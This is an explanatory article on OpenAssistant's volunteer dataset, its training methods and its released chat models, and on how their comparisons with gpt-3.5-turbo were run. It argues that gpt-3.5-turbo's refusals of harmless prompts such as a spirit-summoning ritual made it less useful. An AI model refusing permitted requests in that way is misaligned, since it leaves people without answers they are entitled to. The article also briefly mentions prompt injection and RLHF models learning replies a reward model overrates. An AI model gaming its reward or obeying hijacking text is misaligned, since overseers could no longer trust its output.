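# OpenAssistant's released chat models on Pythia, LLaMA, Falcon and Llama 2

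## How OpenAssistant trained its models, and the first releases on Pythia-12B

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project that collected conversations written by people and used them to train chat models that anyone could download. It was backed by LAION, a German non-profit whose image datasets made Stable Diffusion possible. Hahn, in *OpenAssistant*, named the developer Andreas Köpf and the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher as the driving force. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to the project's dataset, OpenAssistant Conversations (OASST1), which contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and rankings of competing replies to the same message. The project began around the turn of 2023, soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. According to Willison's *OpenAssistant is Completed*, Kilcher announced its end on 24 October 2023, when the servers and moderation teams had become more work than the organisers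 could justify.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes the data and the training methods. The paper has two versions, the April paper (14 April 2023) and the revised October paper (31 October 2023), and the work also appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The project's best-known claim was a 48.3% win rate against gpt-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model behind the free version of ChatGPT that spring. This suggested that volunteers' writing might be enough to build a rival. Whether it was depends partly on the models' training data, which changed from one release to the next.

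### Conversation trees and rankings

OASST1 consists of conversation trees. Each tree starts with one opening prompt. Volunteers add replies to it, often more than one, and then replies to those replies. A path from the opening prompt down any branch is a thread, in which two sides take turns. Köpf and colleagues call the sides "prompter" and "assistant" because volunteers wrote both.

The total message count includes many messages from unfinished conversations. Of the 66,497 trees, 52,159 consist of a single prompt that nobody had yet answered. Only 10,968 trees are complete, and they contain 92,365 messages. A further 8,576 messages in the dataset are synthetic (written by a machine). Most messages are in English or Spanish, and a small number of very active people wrote a large share of the text. Among 270 annotators who answered a survey, 89.1% were men and the median age was 26, according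 to Köpf and colleagues.

Volunteers could contaminate the data by pasting in ChatGPT's answers instead of writing their own, which the guidelines forbade. Moderators banned people they caught and deleted their contributions, and the team searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". Köpf and colleagues conceded that these measures could not remove every pasted answer.

Volunteers ranked two or more replies to the same message. Under the guidelines, they were to weigh factual accuracy and helpfulness first, disregard length, and place a reply that admitted not knowing the answer below a correct one but above a wrong one. Several people ranked each set of replies (three, under the settings in the paper). They did not always agree, so the team merged their rankings with "ranked pairs", a voting method devised by the economist Nicolaus Tideman. The method counts how many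 people preferred each reply to each of the others, then accepts these pairwise results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. Suppose two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three put A and B above C, so those results are accepted first. The two-to-one preference for A over B is accepted next, which makes the merged order A, B, C.

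### From conversations to a chat model

A base model is a language model that can only continue text. Given a question, it may continue with another question instead of an answer. To turn base models into assistants, Köpf and colleagues followed the three-stage method OpenAI had published for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT: supervised fine-tuning, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning.

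All three stages need a way to show the model who is speaking. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the team added special tokens to mark the turns. One token opens the prompter's turn, another opens the assistant's, and an end-of-text token closes each, so a whole thread becomes one long string. When someone uses the finished model, the software puts their question in this format and ends the text right after the token that opens the assistant's turn, so that the most natural continuation is a reply.

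Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training that produced the base model, but on these threads. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers that make up the model) to make the correct token more probable. OpenAssistant's one change was to mask the prompter's tokens, so that only errors on the assistant's tokens counted towards the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The model still uses the prompter's messages as context, but it isn't trained to write them.

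The reward model comes next. It starts as a language model, but the team replaced the last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number for the final reply in a conversation. Training needs no absolute marks, only the rankings. With K different replies to one prompt there are K(K−1)/2 possible pairs, written C(K,2), and Köpf and colleagues gave this loss:

`loss(θ) = −1/C(K,2) · E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]`

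Here x is the conversation so far, y_w is the reply that people preferred in a given pair, and y_l is the one they ranked lower. r_θ(x, y) is the score that the reward model, with weights θ, gives to reply y. The sigmoid function σ maps the difference between the two scores to a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the model's estimated probability that people would prefer y_w. The negative logarithm makes the loss larger as this probability falls. E is an average over the data, and dividing by C(K,2) keeps a prompt with many replies from outweighing a prompt with two.

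The loss for a pair is about 0.69 when both replies get the same score (σ = 0.5), about 0.13 when the preferred reply scores 2 points higher, and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, all the scores could drift up or down together, so the team could add an optional term to limit this. The team judged a reward model by how often it picked the better reply in pairs held back from training.

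In the last stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the SFT model writes replies to unanswered questions, the reward model scores them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the SFT model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Because the reward model predicts people's judgements imperfectly, the model can learn to write replies that the reward model overrates. To limit this, OpenAssistant subtracted a "KL penalty" at every token, which grows as the new model's probabilities move away from those of the original SFT model.

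OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies written by other volunteers, whereas OpenAI's annotators had ranked replies written by the SFT model for InstructGPT. OpenAssistant used these rankings because it was already collecting them for quality control. This change to the InstructGPT recipe may have mattered a good deal, because the reward model learned to tell good human writing from bad and then had to judge machine writing, which goes wrong in different ways. Köpf and colleagues reported that their RLHF models did not show the uniform, significant gains over SFT that OpenAI had found. They suggested the difference in rankings as a partial explanation but had not tested it. The Pythia chat models described below are all SFT models, so this problem does not affect them.

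### Names and main releases

OpenAssistant put a model's training history in its name. In *oasst-sft-4-pythia-12b-epoch-3.5*, "oasst" is the project, "sft" is the training method, "4" is the iteration, and "pythia-12b" is the base model, Pythia with 12 billion weights. The last part means that the team saved this copy after three and a half passes (epochs) through the data. The training command asked for eight epochs, so the published copy seems to have been saved less than halfway through the planned training.

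The parts of a model's name did not follow a fixed order. The name "pythia-12b-sft-v8-7k-steps" lists the base model first and gives training steps instead of epochs. OpenAssistant's *pythia-12b-sft-v8-2.5k-steps* (2023) is an earlier checkpoint from the same series. Other names include "rlhf" for models that went through the last training stage, or "mix" for a blend of datasets.

The table lists the main releases. The exact dates for *pythia-12b-sft-v8-7k-steps*, *oasst-sft-6-llama-30b-xor* and *llama2-70b-oasst-sft-v10* (all 2023) come from their upload histories on Hugging Face, where OpenAssistant posted its models. The other dates are inferred from the training data or sample outputs.

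| Base model | Release | Date | Licence | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | SFT-1 | about 9 March 2023 | Apache 2.0 | full weights |
| Pythia-12B | SFT-4 | after 25 March 2023 | Apache 2.0 | full weights |
| Pythia-12B | SFT v8 | 7 May 2023 | Apache 2.0 | full weights |
| LLaMA-30B | SFT-6 | 22 April 2023 | "other" (Meta's non-commercial terms for LLaMA) | XOR files, useless without Meta's original weights |
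| Falcon-40B | SFT mix | after 2 June 2023 | permissive licence on the base model | full weights |
| Llama 2 70B | SFT v10 | 21 August 2023 | Llama 2 licence | full weights |

OpenAssistant also published a chat model on CodeLlama, Meta's variant of Llama 2 for programming.

### Three chat models on Pythia

Pythia comes from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models and built Pythia to study how such models behave. It was not the strongest base model in early 2023, but it could be used without legal trouble. Köpf and colleagues contrasted its permissive open-source licence with the bespoke non-commercial licence of Meta's powerful LLaMA. Anyone could download Pythia's weights, and EleutherAI had also published the training text, a de-duplicated version of the Pile, a large text collection. OpenAssistant wanted to release every part of its assistant openly, and few other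 base models would have allowed that.

OpenAssistant made its first and simplest model, SFT-1, by fine-tuning Pythia-12B on about 22,000 demonstrations that volunteers had written before 7 March 2023. It also published the model's continuations of 250 random prompts. In the model card, the description that accompanies a model on Hugging Face, OpenAssistant warned that the model was "known to fail horribly at answering math and coding questions", that its answers often looked convincing but were false, and that it was usable only in English.

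To show the prompt format, the team included in the model card the model's answer to a question about the history of the word "meme". The answer is fluent and well organised, but it misdates Richard Dawkins's coinage of the word in *The Selfish Gene* to the 1990s instead of 1976.

SFT-4 was the model that came into wide use. OpenAssistant's model card describes it as Pythia-12B fine-tuned on human demonstrations collected before 25 March 2023. However, the training configuration on the same card lists Alpaca alongside the volunteers' data. Alpaca is a set of instructions and answers that Stanford researchers generated with a language model, and Köpf and colleagues considered such machine-written sets limited in complexity, creativity and quality. The training command also loaded an intermediate model called "pythia-12b-pre-2000" instead of EleutherAI's own weights. Judging by its name, this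 model had already gone through 2,000 steps of other training. SFT-4 is therefore a poor test of what the volunteers' conversations could achieve alone.

The same configuration allowed volunteer messages in 20 European languages, including Russian, Ukrainian, Bulgarian and Serbian, but OpenAssistant still labelled the result an English model. That label probably describes the model's abilities better than the list of languages does, because so much of the data is in English. An undated count on Hugging Face shows 474,828 downloads in a month, and other developers had built 141 adapters (small add-on trainings) for the model.

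By the v8 model of May 2023, volunteers' conversations were one ingredient among many. OpenAssistant combined an OASST export of 6 May with seven other sources:

- 40% of the Vicuna data, in which people wrote the prompts and a language model the answers
- 40% of a 70,000-example set from WizardLM, also machine-written
- Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions from the company Databricks
- Code Alpaca, for programming
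- instructions for school mathematics
- half of a set about writing poems
- a 5% sample of RedPajama

The additions for code and mathematics address failings that the team had admitted in SFT-1. Any improvement would appear in the October paper's benchmarks, which used v8 to represent the Pythia line.

This was the second of two rounds of training. In the first, the team trained an intermediate model on a still wider range of instruction data for more than 12,500 steps of 128 examples each, or about 1.6 million examples. OpenAssistant marked that model as internal and "not ready for use", and disclosed a flaw in its training data. One source, GPT4All, is a collection of answers from gpt-3.5-turbo, and more than 1,800 of its entries contained the phrase "as a language model", boilerplate that ChatGPT used to decline or qualify requests. The team wrote a filter only after training on the unfiltered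 data. OpenAssistant had searched its volunteers' messages for traces of ChatGPT, but it still trained this model on ChatGPT's answers in bulk through GPT4All.

Hahn reported the publishers' description of OpenAssistant as the first fully open-source instruction-tuned model trained on human data. Of the three Pythia models, only SFT-1 fits that description without qualification, based on the evidence OpenAssistant published in its own model cards.

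### What the licence allowed and what the paper advised

OpenAssistant released all three models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits commercial use. The Decoder, an AI news site, noted this in its coverage of the April release and contrasted the models with the LLaMA models, which businesses could not use. The chip maker Graphcore offered SFT-4 on its hardware as a "truly open-source model" for commercial use "without restrictions".

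In the April paper, by contrast, the team advocated using its models "in academic research contexts only", as quoted by The Decoder. Köpf and colleagues kept that advice in the October paper. They cautioned that moderation might have missed harmful messages, that the contributors were a narrow group, and that the models might behave unsafely and were likely to be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text fed to a model contains instructions that hijack it.

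The licence and the paper's advice don't conflict legally, because the licence covers what people may do with the model and the advice concerned what was prudent. But someone who found SFT-4 on Hugging Face or Graphcore's page would see the permission, and would have to read the paper's limitations section to find the warning.

### How open the Pythia release was

A group at Radboud University in the Netherlands maintains the European Open Source AI Index, which provides an outside view of the project's openness. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) introduced the index and argued that openness has several parts and comes in degrees, so users learn little from the label "open source" alone. Many companies, for example, publish a model's weights but not its training data. The index therefore judges each system on 14 features in three groups (availability, documentation and access). The criteria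 in its *main-database* allow each feature to be marked open, partial or closed.

Open Assistant is ninth of the 123 systems in the European Open Source AI Index listing of 27 August 2026, and Llama 2 is 103rd. The list appears to run from most to least open, since the last entry is Lumo, an assistant that the index's editors have called the least open of all.

The European Open Source AI Index's *Open Assistant* entry concerns the v8 model. It links to published weights and training data for both the base model and the chat model, and to the training code and its documentation. The editors counted the preprint as partial because it covers the conversations but not the base model. They also found no packaged version of the software, and noted that some of the web pages recording the hardware have gone offline. Kalra (2025) explained that the label "Limited" at the top of the entry refers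 to performance, not openness, and is used for small specialised models and for older ones that newer designs have surpassed.

The entry should be read with some caution. It gives a release date of February 2023, which is before the 7 March cut-off for the data in SFT-1, and v8 came later still. It lists only OASST1 as training data for the chat model, omitting Vicuna, WizardLM and the rest of the v8 mixture. The omission also matters for the licence rating, because the index's top mark requires an approved open-source licence for every data source, and the entry lists only Apache 2.0. The high placing is probably still fair for a project that published its data, code and weights together, but it applies only to the Pythia models. OpenAssistant could not offer the same openness once it built on Meta's models.

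## The preference study against gpt-3.5-turbo, and what other tests found

The April paper based its claim to rival ChatGPT on a Pythia model. Köpf and colleagues showed people pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from this model and one from gpt-3.5-turbo, and asked which they preferred. They received 348 submissions with 7,042 comparisons, of which 16.4% were ties. In the remaining 5,889, people chose OpenAssistant's answer 48.3% of the time, with a reported margin of error of ±1.28 percentage points.

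The team also described OpenAssistant's answers as "93.5% as preferable" as those of gpt-3.5-turbo. This figure is OpenAssistant's win rate divided by gpt-3.5-turbo's (48.3% by 51.7%), but readers could mistake it for a share of the votes. With ties counted, OpenAssistant won about 40% of the comparisons and gpt-3.5-turbo about 43%. The margin of error on OpenAssistant's 48.3% runs from 47.0% to 49.6%, entirely below 50%, so gpt-3.5-turbo was slightly ahead by the project's own statistics. It was still surprising that a model with 12 billion weights, free for anyone to download, came so close.

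### How the study worked

The 22 prompts came from the project's "prompt lottery", the pool of volunteer-written opening prompts from which the software picked some for others to answer. Some asked for facts (the history of the word "meme", the founding of Google), others for code or advice, and a few for things a commercial chatbot might refuse. Each model answered each prompt once, on 11 April 2023, with the same settings. These were a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.9, which control how random the choice of words is, along with a repetition penalty and a limit of 512 tokens. The limit seems to have cut short at least one of OpenAssistant's answers, a list of vegetarian substitutes for Parmesan that stops in the middle of a recipe.

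The team posted the survey on OpenAssistant's Discord server and on social media. It removed the models' names from the answers and shuffled the order of both prompts and answers, so that raters could not just vote for the project they supported. The blinding was imperfect, because four of gpt-3.5-turbo's 22 answers contain the words "As an AI language model". The team had searched volunteers' messages for nearly the same giveaway phrase, and people from the Discord server would have known it well. The prompts also came from the community whose writing OpenAssistant's model had trained on, so they may have suited it better than strangers' questions would.

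Köpf and colleagues described the tested model as Pythia-12B fine-tuned on OpenAssistant's data and Alpaca, but did not name the release. It was probably SFT-4, which fits that description and dates from shortly before the study. Because the model was also trained on Alpaca, even a flawless study could not have shown that volunteers' writing alone was enough to match gpt-3.5-turbo.

### What 22 prompts can show

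The margin of error follows from the standard formula for a proportion:

`1.96 × √(0.483 × 0.517 / 5,889) ≈ 0.0128`

This formula treats each vote as an independent piece of evidence, but about 320 people voted on each pair of answers. More votes on the same 22 pairs would have measured opinion of those pairs more precisely, without adding any evidence about how the two models compare on other questions.

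The difference matters because the results varied widely from prompt to prompt. Köpf and colleagues listed the votes for each prompt, and OpenAssistant's win rate ranged from 7.6%, on the consequences of time travel, to 94.6%, on a ritual for summoning spirits. The standard deviation between prompts is about 26 points. If the prompts are the sample, the standard error is roughly 26/√22, or 5.5 points, and the margin of error is about ±11 points instead of ±1.28. The study is then compatible with a clear lead for either model. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each model wrote only one answer per prompt and a second might have been better or worse.

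### The refusals

Most of OpenAssistant's large wins came on prompts that gpt-3.5-turbo refused or sidestepped. It refused four outright and sidestepped two others, declining to give a requested rating in one and to pose as a human in the other.

| Prompt | gpt-3.5-turbo | Votes for OpenAssistant | Votes for gpt-3.5-turbo | OpenAssistant's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ritual for summoning spirits | refused | 300 | 17 | 94.6% |
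| Obtaining people's financial and identity data by hacking | refused | 259 | 48 | 84.4% |
| Rating a painkiller from 1 to 10 | gave no rating | 259 | 50 | 83.8% |
| Introducing itself as a regular human | did not play the part | 216 | 51 | 80.9% |
| Joe Biden against Joe Rogan in a street fight | refused | 188 | 70 | 72.9% |
| Building a bomb | refused | 219 | 86 | 71.8% |

On the four refused prompts together, OpenAssistant won by 966 votes to 221. On the other 18 it won 1,890 of 4,718 votes, or 40.1%. Without the two sidestepped prompts as well, its win rate falls to 34.2%, which means that gpt-3.5-turbo won almost two votes in three when both models attempted the task. (The totals by prompt include 22 more votes than the overall count, too few to affect any of this.)

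The refusals should count, so neither 34% nor 40% should be treated as the true score. A chatbot that won't say how people have tried to summon spirits is less useful than one that will, and raters could reasonably mark it down. Hahn thought this was a good example because such rituals are part of cultural and religious history, and because a single American provider should not decide what people can ask about them. The street-fight question was equally harmless.

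On the bomb and hacking prompts, OpenAssistant gave warnings followed by general steps, and raters preferred its answers to gpt-3.5-turbo's refusals by 478 votes to 134. A company that had trained its model to refuse such requests would have counted the refusals as successes, but the study counted them as losses. It therefore combined two things that a buyer or researcher would want to measure separately: how well a model can answer, and which questions its makers want it to answer.

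Raters may also have had trouble spotting wrong answers. OpenAssistant rated the painkiller 8 out of 10 "based on available statistics" without citing any. It narrowly beat gpt-3.5-turbo on a question about GLaDOS, the villain of the *Portal* video games, though its answer mentioned *Portal: Origins*, a game that Valve, the series' maker, never released. Its answer on why spaceships need large rockets got 45.2% of the votes, although it wrongly suggested that a ship's weight would slow it down in space without further thrust.

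OpenAssistant lost by wide margins where its errors were easier to spot. When asked why a short Haskell program for computing factorials failed, gpt-3.5-turbo correctly explained that even numbers skip the line meant to stop the calculation. OpenAssistant blamed the indentation and won 11.2% of the votes. Its Python program for drawing a bar chart from a user's data took no input from the user (29.6%). For learning Russian, it recommended "Podcasts and podcasts", with three language-learning products as examples (10.7%). These results fit OpenAssistant's warning that SFT-1 failed at mathematics and code, and they suggest that SFT-4, if that was the model tested, was not much better.

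### Criticism and the October paper

Hahn noticed this weakness at the time, attributing part of the result to OpenAssistant's looser limits and writing that the figure would drop to about 40% without some of the positive outliers. Hahn did not say which outliers these were, but this is close to the 40.1% for the prompts that gpt-3.5-turbo did not refuse. Hahn still considered 40% a strong result, which is fair for a free model of this size.

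Jeremy Howard, the founder of the machine-learning organisation fast.ai, criticised the project on Twitter for presenting its assistant as the first fully open-source chat model that could compete with gpt-3.5-turbo. Hahn, who reported the criticism, agreed that the claim was probably a bit exaggerated. Hahn's article contains no direct reply, but it quotes one of the main developers as saying that the evaluation measured only human preferences. No scientific evaluation of the model's capabilities existed yet.

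The study tested only one Pythia model. The Decoder described both the Pythia and the LLaMA models and directly afterwards said that the chatbots' results should approach those of gpt-3.5-turbo "according to a comparative study with volunteers", which could suggest that the study covered both.

By October, Köpf and colleagues had dropped the headline claim of near parity with gpt-3.5-turbo. In the revised abstract they wrote only that models trained on their data improved on their base models in standard benchmarks, and in the results section they replaced the preference study with a table of automatic tests. They now described open models as close to ChatGPT on some benchmarks and far behind on others, a much weaker but better supported claim.

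### Chatbot Arena: people's votes on their own prompts

A broader comparison was available within weeks of the April paper. LMSYS, the research group behind the chat model Vicuna, had opened a public voting site, which *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) described in early May. A visitor types any prompt, two randomly chosen models answer side by side, and the visitor can continue the conversation before voting. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and LMSYS counted only votes cast while the names were hidden. As in OpenAssistant's study, people judged the answers, but here they also wrote the prompts, which numbered in the thousands.

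LMSYS turned the votes into Elo ratings, the system chess players use. A model gains points when it wins, and gains more for beating a highly rated opponent. The difference between two ratings R_A and R_B predicts how often A should beat B:

`P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))`

Equal ratings mean a 50% win rate, and a lead of 200 points means about 76%. A win rate of 48.3% corresponds to a deficit of 12 points.

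The first leaderboard covered nine open models and no commercial ones. OpenAssistant's Pythia model came third, behind Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, both built on LLaMA. A week later, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) added gpt-3.5-turbo, and OpenAssistant ranked seventh of 13. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023), OpenAssistant ranked 13th of 17. The table adds the ratings from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) and the expected win rates calculated from the formula.

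| Leaderboard | Votes in total | gpt-3.5-turbo | OpenAssistant Pythia-12B | Gap | OpenAssistant's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | 13,000 | 1155 | 928 | 227 | 21% |
| 25 May 2023 | 27,000 | 1143 | 921 | 222 | 22% |
| 22 June 2023 | 42,000 | 1130 | 924 | 206 | 23% |

The OpenAssistant entry on the June leaderboard is almost certainly the model from the preference study, or a very closely related one, since the leaderboard's data file, *leaderboard table 20230619* (2023), links the entry to SFT-4. Its expected win rate was between a fifth and a quarter, compared with nearly half in the preference study.

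Win rates calculated from ratings are approximate. Zheng and colleagues found that they predicted actual results "relatively well", but in the 10 May data GPT-4 won 82% of its decided matches against Vicuna-13B, while the ratings imply 75%. Ties don't explain the contrast with the preference study. Elo ratings usually count a tie as half a win, and counted that way, OpenAssistant would have scored 48.6% in its own study.

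The mix of prompts probably explains gpt-3.5-turbo's stronger result in the Arena better than any leniency toward refusals. The model refused four of the 22 prompts in OpenAssistant's study, or 18%, and ordinary visitors to the Arena probably made such requests less often. Arena voters do not seem to have been more lenient. LMSYS observed that casual users punished a refusal more than a subtly wrong answer, and that Google's PaLM 2 lost many of its contests for this reason. gpt-3.5-turbo faced the same voters and still finished more than 200 points ahead of OpenAssistant's model. OpenAssistant's weakness outside English may have contributed, but most of the Arena's prompts were in English.

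LMSYS had reservations about the site because visitors seldom asked hard questions and, when they did, often could not tell which answer was right. Both problems tend to hide differences between strong and weak models, so they are no reason to think the real gap was smaller.

### Tests with GPT-4 as the judge

People's votes are slow to collect, and by June LMSYS had added MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups in eight categories such as writing, reasoning and coding. GPT-4 graded the answers out of 10. OpenAssistant's Pythia model scored 4.32 to gpt-3.5-turbo's 7.94, which put it 26th of 31 models and slightly below Alpaca-13B. An OpenAssistant model built on LLaMA-30B scored 6.41, about the same as PaLM 2's chat model (6.40) but well below gpt-3.5-turbo.

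LMSYS listed four known problems with using GPT-4 to judge other models: it may prefer whichever answer comes first, longer answers, and its own answers, and it makes mistakes when grading mathematics and reasoning. Answer order can't have affected these scores, because GPT-4 was given one answer at a time. GPT-4 might have favored OpenAI's style, which would have helped gpt-3.5-turbo, but the only such bias LMSYS reported was GPT-4's possible preference for its own answers. LMSYS also reported that GPT-4, with some precautions, agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. Human voters in the Arena reached much the same verdict on the Pythia model.

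The June leaderboard also included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose scores don't depend on human preferences. It covers subjects from law to physics, with four options per question. gpt-3.5-turbo scored 70.0%, the LLaMA-30B model 56.0%, and the Pythia model 27.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Much of a model's score reflects its base model, since fine-tuning on conversations teaches it how to reply more than it teaches new facts. This helps explain how SFT-4 could write answers that people liked and still be so unreliable.

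These leaderboards have no Arena ratings for the LLaMA models, so their comparison with gpt-3.5-turbo depends on GPT-4's judgments. A second test of this kind, *AlpacaEval*, used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. ChatGPT won 86.1% of these comparisons. OpenAssistant's LLaMA model with RLHF won 66.5%, behind the 70.4% won by Vicuna-13B, a model less than half its size. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* warns that GPT-4 may favour longer answers or models trained on its own answers, so small differences in this ranking deserve little weight.

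OpenAssistant's LLaMA model and ChatGPT were each compared with text-davinci-003, but not with each other. The odds of beating text-davinci-003 were 1.99 to 1 for the LLaMA model and 6.19 to 1 for ChatGPT. If these results combine as Elo ratings assume, the LLaMA model would beat ChatGPT only about 24% of the time.

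## The LLaMA-30B models and their release as XOR files

OpenAssistant's LLaMA-30B models did better than its Pythia models in outside tests, largely because LLaMA-30B was the stronger base model. Despite its name, it has about 33 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as Pythia-12B. But Meta's license terms made it hard for anyone else to publish a fine-tuned copy.

### Meta's licence

Meta described LLaMA's licence as "a noncommercial license focused on research use cases" (quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2023). It decided case by case who received the weights, and intended them for academic researchers, people at government and civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories. These terms were poorly suited to OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that wanted to give everyone a chatbot.

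Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* allows licensees to distribute the software and make derivative works from it, solely for their own non-commercial research. They must attach a copy of the licence and a copyright notice to anything they pass on. But a licensee cannot extend this permission to others. If OpenAssistant had posted a fine-tuned LLaMA publicly, people who downloaded it would have had no right to use it unless Meta had separately given them one. The ban on commercial use also covers derivative works, and any breach ends the licence automatically.

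OpenAssistant concluded on its LLaMA model cards that it was "not possible to directly distribute LLaMA-based models". The agreement is a little less strict, as it leaves some room for sharing between researchers, but OpenAssistant's reading was sensible for files that anyone could download.

### How an XOR file works

OpenAssistant's solution was to publish only the difference between its weights and Meta's. XOR, short for "exclusive or", compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. For a single byte it works like this:

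```
original byte      10110100
fine-tuned byte    10011100
XOR of the two     00101000
```

The 1s in the last line mark the two bits that fine-tuning changed. Applying XOR to the original byte and that line flips those two bits and restores the fine-tuned byte: 10110100 XOR 00101000 = 10011100. Without the original byte, 00101000 is of little use, because 256 different pairs of bytes would produce it.

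In *What exactly does xor_codec.py do?*, the Hugging Face user vgoklani asked the team to explain the script that does this for the whole model, and another user replied with a commented copy of the code. The script reads the XOR file and the original in blocks of 4,096 bytes, combines them and writes out the result. It matches bytes only by their position in the file. If the original is too short or too long, the script pads or trims it and continues without an error.

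The method therefore works only if the user's copy of LLaMA matches OpenAssistant's bit for bit. In a 16-bit weight, an error in the last bit changes the value by at most about 0.1%, but an error in the highest exponent bit makes it 65,536 times too large or too small. A copy with the right weights in a different order would produce noise, because the script would combine almost every byte with the wrong one.

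This is why the model card's instructions are long. Users first had to convert Meta's files to Hugging Face's format, and different versions of the conversion software could write different bytes. OpenAssistant therefore specified Python 3.10, one exact revision of Hugging Face's Transformers library and exact versions of four other packages. It also listed checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents that almost certainly change if any bit does. Users checked five checksums for Meta's original files, 14 after the conversion and 15 for the finished model. They could expect one warning message, and any other meant something had gone wrong.

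### Vicuna's additive differences

A few weeks earlier, on 30 March 2023, LMSYS had released the first Vicuna models as "delta weights", also citing compliance with the LLaMA licence. Each delta is the fine-tuned weight minus the original LLaMA weight. If a weight is 0.5000 in LLaMA and 0.5030 in the fine-tuned model, the published number is 0.0030, which the user adds to the LLaMA weight.

Addition tolerates differences in a user's LLaMA files better than XOR does. A typical script, *apply delta*, finds each set of weights by name, so their order in the file does not matter. A user whose original weight was 0.5001 would end up with 0.5031, which is close enough to the intended value. LMSYS could therefore ask for a minimum version of Transformers, whereas OpenAssistant needed an exact one, but LMSYS also traced some users' problems to how they had converted LLaMA.

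The XOR method restores the fine-tuned file exactly, so users can check that they have the same model OpenAssistant trained. Adding 16-bit numbers can introduce small rounding errors. XOR decoding also needs very little memory, whereas LMSYS estimated that applying the delta for the 13-billion-weight Vicuna took around 60 GB unless the user chose a lower-memory mode.

Neither download was usable on its own, and LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* warned that the delta "cannot be used directly". The practice was common in 2023. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also released *Tulu 30B*, a LLaMA model trained partly on OASST1, as a difference from the original weights.

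### What users had to do, and what others posted

OpenAssistant uploaded its first LLaMA model, SFT-6, on 22 April 2023. It revised the instructions twice that day and six more times by 27 April. The team had tested the process only on Linux, and some users reported that it failed on Windows. On the card for a later model, OpenAssistant warned that line endings were one cause. Windows often ends a line of text with two characters where Linux uses one, and each extra character shifts everything after it, so the XOR produces the wrong output.

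Obtaining the original LLaMA weights was the greater difficulty. OpenAssistant told people who could not get them that they "may still be able to complete this process" with a copy that a third party had posted on Hugging Face. OpenAssistant offered no support for this route, but the copy was already in the right format, so users could skip most of the steps. The European Open Source AI Index noted in its entry on StableVicuna, a similar model, that leaked LLaMA weights were also "in wide circulation". So in practice, the XOR format did little to limit the model to people whom Meta had approved.

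Others soon removed the need for XOR files by posting ready-to-run copies. OpenAssistant posted SFT-7 on 28 April, according to the upload history of its *oasst-sft-7-llama-30b-xor* (2023). By the next day, *OpenAssistant Llama 30b 4bit* (2023) contained a ready-to-run quantised copy, which stores each weith fewer bits, and one version fitted on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Someone else posted *OpenAssistant LLaMA 30B SFT 7 GPTQ 4-bit* after decoding the XOR files and confirming every checksum. The page for *OpenAssistant SFT 7 Llama 30B GGML* lists compressed versions between 13.6 and 26.7 GB and links to an unquantised 16-bit copy, the kind of copy OpenAssistant had said it could not distribute.

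### Were the XOR files legal?

In the discussion that vgoklani started, an OpenAssistant member wrote that the team distributed XORs "to comply with their license". Peter van der Putten, who directed the AI lab at the software company Pega, disagreed in a tweet quoted in VentureBeat's *Hugging Face launches open source version of ChatGPT* (2023). He wrote that "just publishing xor'ed weights is not enough to satisfy the terms" and that businesses could not use the model.

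Van der Putten's view on business use was well founded. Anyone who rebuilds the model has a derivative work of LLaMA, and Meta's ban on commercial use applies to it however they obtained the files. Ballard Spahr likewise treated Vicuna as available only for non-commercial purposes.

It is less clear whether OpenAssistant was free to publish the XOR files. They contain no usable copy of Meta's weights, but OpenAssistant computed them from those weights, so Meta could have argued that they were derivative works too. OpenAssistant also weakened its case by directing people to an unofficial copy of LLaMA in its own instructions, since the format was meant to require that users already had the original.

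### SFT-6 and SFT-7

The two supervised models, SFT-6 and SFT-7, came out six days apart. OpenAssistant published each model's training configuration on its model card, and the two configurations differ mainly in the number of epochs and the amount of Vicuna data.

| | SFT-6 | SFT-7 |
|---|---|---|
| XOR files posted | 22 April 2023 | 28 April 2023 |
| Planned epochs | 8 | 4 |
| Part of the Vicuna dataset used | 80% | 100% |
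| Vicuna data seen in full training, in multiples of the whole dataset | 6.4 | 4 |
| Other datasets | OASST1, Dolly, school mathematics, Code Alpaca | the same |

The percentages are the portion of the Vicuna dataset that OpenAssistant loaded, not Vicuna's share of the training mix. That share must have been higher in SFT-7, because the other datasets stayed the same. But SFT-7 would have been trained on less Vicuna text in total, because OpenAssistant planned half as many passes through the data. The published copies may come from before the planned end of training. The October paper lists the model as "oasst-sft-7e3-llama-30b", which probably means a copy saved after the third epoch.

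Like the Pythia v8 model, SFT-7 was trained from an intermediate model, which its configuration lists as step 3,500 of "llama-30b-super-pretrain". The volunteers' conversations in this second round of training covered 20 European languages.

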